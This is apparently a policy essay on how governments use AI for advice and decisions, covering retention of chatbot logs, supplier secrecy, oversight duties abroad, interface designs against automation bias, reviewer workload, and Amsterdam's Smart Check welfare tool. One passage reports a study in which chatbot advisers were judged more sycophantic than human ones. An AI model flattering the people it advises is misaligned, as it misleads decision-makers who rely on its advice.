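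The National Archives is treating chatbots much like notepads, a comparison that suits minor tasks better than analysis. Officials have never had to keep rough notes that they didn't circulate or rely on, and storing every request to tidy up an email would be pointless. But a junior analyst who throws away their notes still remembers some of the work, and a colleague or a court can ask about it. After an official closes a chat, nobody remembers the analysis, though the official may remember the conclusion.

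In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn that agencies that don't create records of their AI use in effect shield their decisions from oversight. The guidance does allow agencies to keep such records. It recommends formal AI policies and gives the example of an agency that keeps the prompts its staff used to search for documents after a public request, in case it later has to prove that the search was adequate. Agencies could do the same with prompts used to rank policies.

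Some states already go further. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* treats any AI interaction that is part of an official's job as a public record, even on a personal account. North Carolina's retention rules cover prompts as well as outputs, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. Journalists in Washington state used records requests to get city officials' ChatGPT logs, which shows that outsiders can read such logs if they have been kept. According to CSDA (2026), an association of California's special districts, the logs showed that staff had used ChatGPT to draft policy documents, speeches and letters from mayors.

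### What suppliers keep to themselves

Even a complete chat log doesn't include the model itself. An off-the-shelf product such as Gemini isn't a federal record, and its maker may treat how it works as a trade secret.

American courts faced this problem before language models. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing even though the company behind it wouldn't reveal how it weighed its factors. The court required only that judges receive a written warning about this and the score's other limits. But a year later, a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers who faced dismissal over secret performance scores go ahead with a claim of unfair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check whether the scores were right.

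Federal purchasing rules make the secrecy harder to overcome. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* explains that agencies usually buy AI through Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers commercial products. The rules grew out of a 1994 law meant to let the government buy as quickly as a business does. Agencies must look for a suitable commercial product first, and suppliers don't have to give them more rights than other customers get. These rules work well for simple goods such as office chairs, but an agency that buys a model this way may be unable to tell a court how the supplier trained it or get the supplier's audit logs.

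SweetREX, the deregulation tool, runs mainly on Google's Gemini, so an agency using it could have this problem. Even the tool's creator, a third-year economics undergraduate, would know little about what Google put into the model.

The Biden White House issued a memo on buying AI that called for documents on transparency in some cases. The Trump memo that replaced it focused on privacy, government data and American-made products. Neither memo bound suppliers unless an agency included its terms in a contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed contract terms that would bind suppliers directly, and the technology industry objected that the terms threatened its intellectual property. Notice & Comment recommends that agencies instead use Part 15 whenever AI supports decisions they may have to defend in court. Part 15 is a slower procedure, but it lets agencies negotiate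 terms on training and audits.

Information about a model's training may be of limited use. A list of Gemini's training data wouldn't explain why it ranked one policy above another. Amazon once dropped an AI hiring tool because of gender bias in its evaluations, and a buyer can test for that kind of fault. The most useful contract terms would probably let the agency and outside auditors test the model freely, and require that the version the agency used remain available for later tests.

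### Duties in the EU, Canada and Britain

Other governments have written duties specifically for AI or automated decisions. Most of these duties concern decisions about individuals, so they apply only loosely, if at all, to a ranked list of policies.

| | What it covers | Main duty | A ranked list for a minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Listed high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets benefits | Build the system so that people can oversee and override it | Not a listed use |
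| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal systems that make or support decisions about a person or business | Assess the impact and publish the result | Generally outside |
| Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Tools with a significant influence on decisions that affect the public | Publish a description of the tool | Possibly covered |

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people in charge of a high-risk system should understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and be able to disregard that output or stop the system. Under Article 26, whoever uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The NEH's acting chair had the competence but lacked the authority. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone both articles along with other high-risk rules, so they would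 apply to systems used in benefits decisions from December 2027.

Canada's 2019 directive on automated decision-making requires a department to fill in a questionnaire before it launches a system. The answers place the system on one of four levels according to the harm it could do. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. A department that uses proprietary software must also keep the right to access and test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case. American agencies would find it hard to get such a right through an ordinary commercial purchase.

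The British standard has applied to central government departments since 2024, but they were slow to comply. A parliamentary committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025. The records also describe tools only in general terms. The tenant's member of parliament might learn from one that a department uses a chatbot for policy analysis, but not that the chatbot ranked the options for the rent supplement.

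Britain relies more on the old idea that ministers answer for everything their departments do. Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and head of the civil service, restated it in a lecture on 10 November 2026. Romeo (2026) said in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* that civil servants have "no separate legal personality from the Minister". This is the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case in which an official had signed the order to requisition a food factory. The court treated the official's decision as the minister's own, and added that a minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior would have to answer for that in Parliament.

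The same rule would suit software well. A minister who gave the rent question to an unsuitable chatbot would have to answer for choosing it, whether or not anyone could explain its ranking. But Carltona concerned decisions made by people, and Parliament has sometimes made explicit rules for computers. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, lets a computer decide a benefit claim, provided an officer is responsible for its operation.

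An Australian case shows why it helps to settle in advance who answers for a decision. In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then said it hadn't meant to cancel the interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office that it had made no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A government could try the same argument to avoid being bound by other automated output.

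### Are machines easier to question than people?

Critics of algorithmic government fear that politicians will use opaque systems to pass off value judgments as technical results. A minister who thinks families matter more than childless tenants ought to defend that view in public, but it is more comfortable to say that the analysis ranked families first. Caputo wants much more AI in government but takes this danger seriously, calling it "values laundering".

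Politicians hid behind experts long before AI, and as Caputo points out, scholars have made the same complaint about scientific advice. But human experts can object. An economist whose estimate a minister has misused can tell a committee, brief a journalist or resign, and the minister has to take that into account.

Others think AI could make government easier to examine. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argued this about discrimination cases. A manager who rejects a job applicant may not know the real reason. Investigators can't repeat the manager's decision with the applicant's sex changed, but they can run that test on an algorithm thousands of times. Cary Coglianese, writing with David Lehr in 2019, argued that an agency could satisfy American law without publishing its source code by explaining what goal it had given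 the algorithm and showing how well the algorithm met that goal in tests.

Caputo extends the idea from the agency's own AI to everyone who oversees the agency. A legislator's staff could ask a model which assumptions a rule depends on and how the conclusion changes under different ones. The current process is slow and hard to follow. Caputo reports that the EPA took three years to change one number in its fine-particle standard, and that the new rule's introduction, which by law should be "concise", is 200 pages long. Few people outside the agency and the affected industries can follow such a document without help.

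Comparing an algorithm with a human mind is fair, because people do invent reasons after the fact. But Kleinberg and Coglianese were mainly writing about algorithms with a stated goal, such as predicting who will miss a court date. Anyone can read that goal, and later events show how often the predictions were right. An official who asks a language model for the best heatwave plan hasn't stated a goal in that sense, and no later event will show whether the model's ranking of plans put the right value on a life. Unlike with a minister, investigators can still vary the question to see what changes the ranking, but only if someone has kept the material needed to do so.

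| What to keep | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, with attached files and any standing instructions | Whether the question steered the answer |
| Every answer, including the discarded ones | Whether someone kept asking until they liked the result |
| The documents and search results the model used | Which evidence was missing |
| The exact model and settings, in working order | Whether the ranking changes when a cost or the order of options does |
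| Tests from before the agency adopted the tool | Which weaknesses the agency knew about |
| Later edits, and the name of whoever approved the result | Which choices people made, and who made them |

Caputo's proposed "Model and System Dossier" would cover much of this. An agency would record the system's purpose, data, tests, changes and suppliers, name the officials responsible for it, and add the file to the record that courts review. If an update changed the system's behaviour enough to effectively amend a rule, the agency would have to consult the public again. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI to a set standard. Agencies could reuse one audit for many decisions, so this might cost less than today's procedures. But the dossier could also become another long file that nobody reads, which is Caputo's own complaint about the present system. Because the dossier mainly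 describes the system, a court would still need the prompts and answers behind the decision under review.

Keeping a working copy of the model may be the hardest part. The NEH judgment came 13 months after the cancellations, and the Robodebt royal commission reported more than eight years after the first legal warning. By the time a decision is reviewed, the supplier may have withdrawn the model. Agencies could require suppliers to preserve old versions, or use models they can download and store themselves. An official who can delete a chat also shouldn't have the only copy of it.

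Current American rules don't guarantee most of this, so the optimists' case is for now mainly about what a government could do. The case is strongest for benefit claims and similar decisions, where an auditor can check the output against the law. Caputo largely sides with the critics on choices between values, and wants elected bodies to make them, with AI laying out the trade-offs and who would win or lose.

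Full logging would also have drawbacks. Ministers need to ask naive questions and try out bad ideas, and they may stop if they expect to read their words in a newspaper. Officials might also do more of their thinking on their own phones. Governments could reduce both problems by giving the logs to an auditor at once and to the public only after some years, and by adopting Indiana's rule that work done on a personal account still counts.

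## Presenting advice so that officials still have to think

Complete logs help investigators find out why a decision went wrong, but it is better to catch the mistake before anyone acts on it. The layout of the advice affects how likely an official is to do that. A ranked list with one option marked as best leaves the official little to do except agree.

Explaining a recommendation is a weak way to keep officials thinking. According to a summary of earlier tests in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) report five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced mistaken agreement only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. They argue that people skip a check that seems to take more effort than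 it is worth. Designers have therefore tried to make checking easier, or to make officials do some of the reasoning themselves before they can agree. They have mostly tested these designs on people recruited online, and hardly ever on officials.

### Writing down a view first

In the simplest design, the official sees the evidence and enters a decision before the software shows its recommendation. For the heatwave plans, the minister would see the estimates for A, B and C and type a choice with a reason before the ranking appeared. The aim is to reduce anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to an answer they have already seen.

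People can also write that they don't know, but they rarely do when they have AI advice. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%. A minister who has written "I don't know" has a reason to ask for more work before choosing.

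People are still drawn towards an AI's answer after writing down their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates from tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimates and moved about halfway towards them on average. Moving halfway may be sensible, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. But the pathologists moved further when they were short of time, even though time pressure doesn't make the AI more accurate.

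A small test with a language model was also discouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), 34 employees of a large company used AI drafts to help answer staff questions about matters such as leave and health insurance. Half the drafts contained false statements. Having the employees write their own answers first didn't undo the harm from the false drafts, though a test this small could have missed a modest benefit.

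The extra answer takes an official a few minutes. A more serious problem is that people defend what they have written, as the child-protection teams in Douglas County may have done when a risk score contradicted their first decision. This design is therefore probably better suited to a junior reviewer who tends to accept drafts than to a minister with firm opinions.

### Slowing the reader down

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts quick agreement. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and compulsory pauses to do this. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three versions with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. Participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for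 it. The AI was simulated and identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

| | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

People using the forcing designs caught more of the AI's mistakes, but on the questions the AI got wrong they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, they also rejected more of the good advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so a 30-second wait may work as well as writing down an answer. Participants found these designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit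 went mostly to people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait ministers are not selected for.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial AI explanations that left readers to work out the rest. The participants were 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still.

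The test closest to reviewing an automated draft comes from Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 online participants in Britain and the United States review documents written by GPT-4o, such as meeting minutes and an essay on a policy issue. Participants also saw the plan the model had followed. Three of the five plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, a second had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

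People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the "what if" question. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so it isn't clear that either exercise is better than none. In a second analysis, which adjusts for participants' traits, the assumptions exercise even lowered accuracy. Participants didn't report a heavier workload with the exercises. They rated doing both as the most helpful, although it gave no better results. One of the 12 people interviewed separately complained that the "what if" question "interrupted my thought process".

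People resist such interfaces, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest using them only for the small share of decisions they are likely to improve. A ministry might use them for a £100 million scheme but not for a routine reply to a letter.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Decision software usually gives an answer and then explains why it is right, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". The reader can easily judge only whether the defence sounds convincing. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed "evaluative AI" instead, in which the official chooses an option to examine and the software gives the evidence for and against it. The software may rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to recommend one. For example, a minister who chose to examine plan A would read that it saves the most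 lives, but also that it costs the most and would fail in a power cut.

Le and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, tested ways of presenting a model's advice on 302 online participants, who judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. The model was wrong about half of the 12 houses. In those cases, people who saw its recommendation gave the same wrong answer 74% of the time, compared with 53% for people who saw only the evidence for and against each price. But the evidence-only group also disagreed with the model more often when it was right, in 24% of cases compared with 18%. Both groups took about 18 minutes.

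Whether hiding the recommendation helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it is right with probability p and, to favor hiding, that everyone who avoids its wrong answer finds the right one. In a hundred decisions, hiding the recommendation then prevents about 21(1 − p) errors and causes about 7p, so it helps only if p is below about 0.75. Nobody knows what p is when a model ranks policies.

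How well the design works also depends on the quality of the evidence. For one house, the evidence pointed to the wrong price, and everyone accepted that price.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI. The 375 online participants, all in Germany, estimated from 20 facts about a person whether that person earned more than the median. In the evaluative version they had to click to see the evidence, and only 63% opened it in every round. They took about 52 seconds per decision, compared with 41 for people who saw a plain recommendation, and were no more accurate than people without AI. Asked how they had decided, people without AI mentioned about three facts on average, and people with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. The evaluative layout was meant to make people think, but it may have let them leave some of the thinking to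 the software. However, the model was hardly more accurate than the participants, so they had little to gain from its help.

Showing the evidence without requiring a click may explain part of the difference between the two results. Neither test involved officials, who have more at stake than people in an online survey and often less time.

### A model that argues the other side

An official can also ask a second model, or the same one in a new chat, for the best case against the top-ranked plan, and read it alongside the case for the plan. This should help most when the official's question has steered the first answer.

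There is little evidence on how well this works. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools that help members of the public check AI claims against science articles. The AI explanations it tested told people what to decide, and it suggests trying explanations that give the case for and against a claim. Earlier work on checking claims found such explanations promising, and they "may reduce (though not eliminate) over-reliance".

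A language model can write an objection to the advice in seconds, but officials then have twice as much to read. A well-written objection is also no sign of a real problem, because a model can argue almost any side fluently. ChatGPT, for example, found a way to connect a Dutch colonial house with DEI. This is less of a problem with a human opponent. A minister who dislikes the advice may use the objection to reject it without thinking further.

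An objection is more useful if someone can check it. An adviser can check "Plan A needs electricity, and the estimate assumes no power cuts", but not "Plan A may face challenges in implementation", which could be said of any plan. An official could therefore ask the model which single fact, if true, would most damage the plan, and then have someone find out whether it is true.

### The weight at which the winner changes

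With weights of 0.6 for lives and 0.2 each for cost and equity, the heatwave plans make this ranked list:

1. Plan A, cooling in hospitals and care homes: 0.60 (recommended)
2. Plan B, nurse visits: 0.50
3. Plan C, shutters: 0.40

The list doesn't show the monetary value of a life used in the ranking. A table of the same estimates can instead show how much weight officials would have to give to lives for each plan to rank first. The amounts in brackets are the monetary values of a life at which the top-ranked plan changes.

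| How the other goals count | C wins | B wins | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cost counts | Below 0.40 (£2m) | 0.40 to 0.57 | Above 0.57 (£4m) |
| Cost counts twice as much as equity | Below 0.47 (£4m) | 0.47 to 0.53 | Above 0.53 (£5m) |
| Cost and equity count equally | Below 0.50 (£6m) | Never | Above 0.50 (£6m) |

The first row is easy to check by hand. Plan B saves ten more lives than C for an extra £20 million, or £2 million per life, and A saves ten more than B for an extra £40 million, or £4 million per life. In the lower rows equity counts for more, which helps C, so the minister has to put a higher price on a life for A to be the best choice.

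The table keeps the minister from mistaking a value judgement for a result. A spreadsheet can produce it in seconds. With six goals instead of three, the table wouldn't fit on a page, and someone would have to decide which weights to vary.

There seems to be no published trial of such a table with officials. Many tools instead let users set the weights with sliders, which call for some caution. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors' views on AI, describes an earlier experiment in which people who believed they had customised a system were more likely to follow its recommendations, accurate or not. A minister who has moved a slider may likewise trust the estimate of 40 lives more, even though the slider doesn't affect it.

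### Packages of policies

The best choice may be to fund plans B and C together, but neither the list nor the table shows this option because both present the plans as alternatives. Together, B and C cost £100 million, the same as plan A. If they save different people, they save 50 lives a year, ten more than A. Fourteen of those lives are among the poorest fifth, compared with four for A. If the nurses and the shutters would save some of the same people, B and C still save more lives than A as long as fewer than ten people are counted twice each year.

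With three plans an adviser would probably notice this, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check by hand. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, looked at measures against harms from AI in the media. For political manipulation alone they had 31 possible measures, which can be combined into just over two billion packages.

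The researchers scored each package on public support, cost and effect on the harm. Members of the public had suggested the measures and rated how much they wanted each one, and the researchers estimated what each would cost. A language model then rewrote short stories about the harm as if the package were in force, and rated how much less serious the harm had become. The researchers searched the packages with a genetic algorithm, which starts with a random set (about 200 for political manipulation) and scores them all. It makes new packages by combining parts of existing ones, choosing high scorers more often, and occasionally makes a random change. It repeats these steps until the best score stops improving.

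The best package depended heavily on the weights. It usually had one or two measures when harm, cost and public support counted equally, and between 7 and 15 when only harm counted. Two thirds of the packages were unique, and runs with the same weights often produced different packages with similar scores. An official who sees several of these has to ask what each one is for, and may notice that no single package is clearly the best. Barnett and colleagues suggest using this variety as a starting point for deliberation.

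The scores deserve less confidence than the method's complexity suggests. The harm scores are a model's ratings of model-written stories. They are meant to match human ratings, but the human raters barely agreed with one another (in one set, agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect). When cost didn't count, two thirds of the runs selected at least one measure that the researchers had judged legally or technically impossible, such as making it illegal to use AI to misrepresent the facts. A run cost between $60 and $180 and took a couple of days. Only the researchers have tried the method, so no one knows whether policymakers would compare the packages or just take the one with the highest score.

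### Questions and quotations

Some tools give officials questions to answer for themselves. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Navigating value tensions in the use of AI for policy preparation*, Mieras (2025) designed a page on AI for the Policy Compass, the Dutch government's guide to preparing policy. The page describes opportunities and risks, lists approved tools and people who can help, and includes questions about how AI would affect officials' own work. One aim was to keep AI from turning political choices into technical ones without anyone noticing.

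Mieras showed a mock-up page, made in Word, to nine people from one government organisation, most of whom weren't making policy at the time. Four came up with new ways to use AI in their own work. Most expected the page to make users cautious because it displayed the risks so prominently. A few liked its questions, but participants also wanted concrete steps and more help from experts. This is one of the few tests with government staff, but it measured their attitudes, not whether they could spot bad advice. The page takes officials little time to read, and they can easily skip it.

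A stricter rule would require every factual claim to carry a quotation from its source and a link to the page. Under a claim about how many deaths nurse visits prevent, the official would see the sentence quoted from the study. Software can confirm that the sentence exists, which catches invented sources. The official then only has to judge whether the sentence supports the claim, which takes far less effort than redoing the research. In the five studies with 731 people, explanations helped when they reduced the effort of checking in this way.

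A genuine quotation can still mislead. Some of the false drafts in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* used wording that came from the company's documents but didn't answer the question. Quotations also don't help a reader notice an option or a study that the advice leaves out. If a briefing contains 30 claims and each takes a minute to check, following the rule takes half an hour, though a reviewer could check only the claims that matter most.

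### When the minister just wants an answer

A minister with a dozen papers to read in one evening may want a single answer to each. If a paper offers a table of weights instead, the minister can ask an aide which plan to choose, and the aide can paste the table into a chatbot. Making the table then seems only to have delayed the answer. The minister isn't necessarily being lazy. Ministers have advisers so that they don't have to weigh everything themselves, and most of their decisions don't deserve an hour.

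People may also prefer a chatbot's advice to a person's. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with either a chatbot or another person. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Neither kind of advice changed their decisions about donating. An aide who asks a chatbot to choose between heatwave plans may be easier to sway, because the aide may not have a view yet.

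Designs that work by slowing the reader down achieve almost nothing if someone else reads the advice for the minister. A 30-second wait delays only the aide, and the questions in the Policy Compass go unanswered. A view written down in advance is still of some use if the minister wrote it, because the aide then knows what the minister was worried about. A chatbot will readily turn the evidence for and against each plan back into a recommendation, but the evidence stays in the file, along with any opposing argument. Quotations stay there too, and anyone who later doubts the advice can look them up. The aide or the chatbot can choose B and C as a package if the list includes it, but may not think of combining them if the list has only A, B and C as rivals.

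The table of weights holds up better than most formats when advice is summarised, because an adviser can shorten it to one sentence. If cost and equity count equally, that sentence is "Plan A, if you would pay more than £6 million to save a life; otherwise plan C." This is not much longer than "Plan A", and an aide who uses it to pick a plan has to assume how much to pay to save a life. The minister may still skip the condition, but a member of parliament who reads the advice can ask about it.

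## Organising review so that it can change the outcome

Even a well-designed page of advice helps little if the reviewer has only a few minutes to read it. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, drawing on documents obtained by the Washington Post, reports that the deregulation tool SweetREX made decisions on 1,083 sections of federal housing rules in under two weeks. Three employees of the housing department (HUD) also said the department had used the tool, though this doesn't show that HUD repealed anything as a result. Assuming one person reviewed all the sections in ten eight-hour days, they would have had about 4.4 minutes for each.

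In that time the reviewer would have to decide whether a law requires the section. The criteria in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), which includes a guide for reviewers, also cover whether a rule's costs to private parties seem to outweigh its public benefits. Agreeing to a deletion takes little more than selecting "AGREE", while an objection should run to three or four sentences. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking all 1,083 sections would take about 540 hours, which is the work of seven people over the same ten days.

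### Two limits on automation

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) proposes two rules for agencies that use language models to write regulations. The first is that an agency should use only as much AI output as its staff can review. Two reviewers who each have four hours a day and need half an hour per item can check 16 items a day. If the tool produces 100, the other 84 have to wait, or the agency has to find more reviewers.

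The second rule is that agencies shouldn't use AI where checking the output takes about as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check fairly quickly whether a draft rule fits one court decision, but would have to research the law again to confirm that it fits every relevant decision.

Both rules reduce the time that automation saves. If an analyst needs ten hours to write a paper and six to check an automated one properly, the department saves four hours, or 40%, far less than the 93% in DOGE's sales pitch. Ascher accepts this, and recommends extreme scepticism about any plan to automate most of the work on a regulation.

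The second rule may be too strict for some large jobs. Checking an AI summary of 50,000 public comments in full would mean reading all the comments, but an agency can learn a good deal from a test. Ascher suggests running the model on comments on past regulations and comparing the result with what staff found at the time. The error rate may be good enough for a first sort, but it may not be if one missed comment could lead a court to overturn the regulation. Ascher therefore wants the amount of checking to depend on how serious a mistake would be.

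### How to tell whether anyone is checking

A department can measure review in several ways, and people can game all of them.

| Measure | What it can show | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the tool | Change trivial details to reach a target |
| Time per item | Whether anyone could have read the paper | Leave the file open and do something else |
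| Written reasons | Whether the reviewer can defend the verdict | Paste in reasons from a chatbot |
| Random audits | How many approved items are wrong | Choose a friendly auditor |
| Planted errors | What share of known errors reviewers catch | Plant easy errors, or warn the reviewers |

Review times and override rates are usually more informative when they are low. A reviewer who spends twenty seconds on a 12-page paper hasn't read it, but one who spends twenty minutes may not have read it either. An override rate near zero is a warning, while a high one may only mean that the tool is bad or the reviewers are stubborn. The most direct way to measure what errors reviewers miss, and the most expensive, is an audit in which a second person redoes a random sample of approved items without seeing the first verdict.

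Planting errors takes fewer resources. Suppose a department mixes 20 recommendations it knows to be bad with 380 real ones, and the reviewer catches 8 of the 20, or 40%. If 10% of the real recommendations are also wrong, the reviewer would miss about 23 of those 38 errors at the same catch rate.

The 40% figure is rough because the test is small. The 95% interval for the reviewer's true catch rate runs from about 22% to 61%, so between 15 and 30 of the real errors might get past the reviewer. If the department repeated the test for five months and the reviewer caught 40 of 100 errors, the interval would narrow to 31%–50%.

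The estimate is also reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A department that plants only wrong totals, and never a missing option, will overestimate how well its review works. It could plant mistakes like those found in earlier audits. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone acts on the analysis.

A reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 20 planted errors, so the department also has to count how many sound recommendations each reviewer rejects. If the results affect pay, reviewers will put their effort into finding the planted errors. It is better to use the results to set the workload, because a reviewer who catches 40% of errors at thirty papers a week might catch far more at ten.

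A second reviewer helps too. If two people each caught 40% of errors and missed them independently, together they would catch 64%, and about 14 of the 38 real errors would pass instead of 23. But colleagues who share an office and learned the tool from the same people will tend to miss the same errors, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

### Who should do the reviewing

The people who build or promote a tool shouldn't be the ones who judge objections to it. Under the HUD guide, the people who issued the tool's spreadsheet go through objections with the staff who raised them, joined by lawyers "when they are available". If two reviewers disagree, they mark the row as a conflict and contact each other. The guide doesn't name anyone to settle the matter if they still disagree.

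A separate challenge team needs its own manager, access to the tool and its data, and the power to delay a decision. Rotterdam has partly done this with its Algoritmeadviesraad, a small council of academic experts on algorithms in cities, which started work in 2022. Its members are outsiders with no career in the city government to protect, but they only advise.

One team can't examine everything. Caputo notes that American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". A team that spent a week on each of the 445 would need almost ten years. Each large agency would probably need its own team and would still have to choose which tools to examine.

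Objectors need protection as well as permission to speak. The acting chair of the NEH put his doubts in writing, and the cancellations went ahead the next day. A better rule would have paused them until someone with legal authority over the grants had answered him in writing. The objection and the reply should go to the decision-maker with the advice, and nobody who built the tool should write the objector's performance appraisal. Some people will use such a rule merely to delay decisions, so the pause needs a time limit.

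These arrangements are easier to enforce if a named official signs a written protocol before the department uses the tool, much as Turobov and Coyle want for document analysis. The protocol could set the number of papers per reviewer, the lowest acceptable catch rate, and who must stop using the tool if reviewers fall below that rate. Agreeing on a stopping point is much easier before anyone has a successful launch to defend.

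Reviewers also have to stay able to do the analysis themselves. Ascher worries that relying on language models will erode this ability, and quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." A department could have its analysts write one paper in ten without AI and then compare it with an automated version. That would keep them in practice and show where the two versions differ, but it would use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

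### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent years building and testing a tool to detect incorrect welfare applications, then dropped it after a pilot. The city gave several versions of the model to journalists, so Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project in unusual detail.

In the existing system, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

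The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that lets people see how much each characteristic adds to a score.

According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the Dutch register of algorithms, one employee checked whether an application flagged for a high score needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city also planned to train staff and give them instructions on avoiding automation bias.

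The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others that advised it on welfare. The council's comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. Because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, the council thought it disproportionate to run an algorithm on all of them, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

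The data scientists then had to define "fair". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* applies four definitions to the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those whose applications were fine | 25.9% | 43.9% |
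| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Under the model, non-Dutch people fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch people on the last. If the groups differ in how often their applications contain real problems, a model generally can't be equal on all four. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a value judgement, much like setting a weight, and the city at least made it openly.

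In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups nearly vanished, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction also made the model less fair to parents, a group it wasn't meant to affect.

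In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the old process had, and was no better at finding the applications with problems. The bias had also reversed, so that the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications at the same time. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers, which would have left the city without a direct comparison.

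The model probably produced the extra flags because its scores were far too high. More than half of the cases in its training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the score needed for a flag.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. It would then have wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, a 22% gap, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

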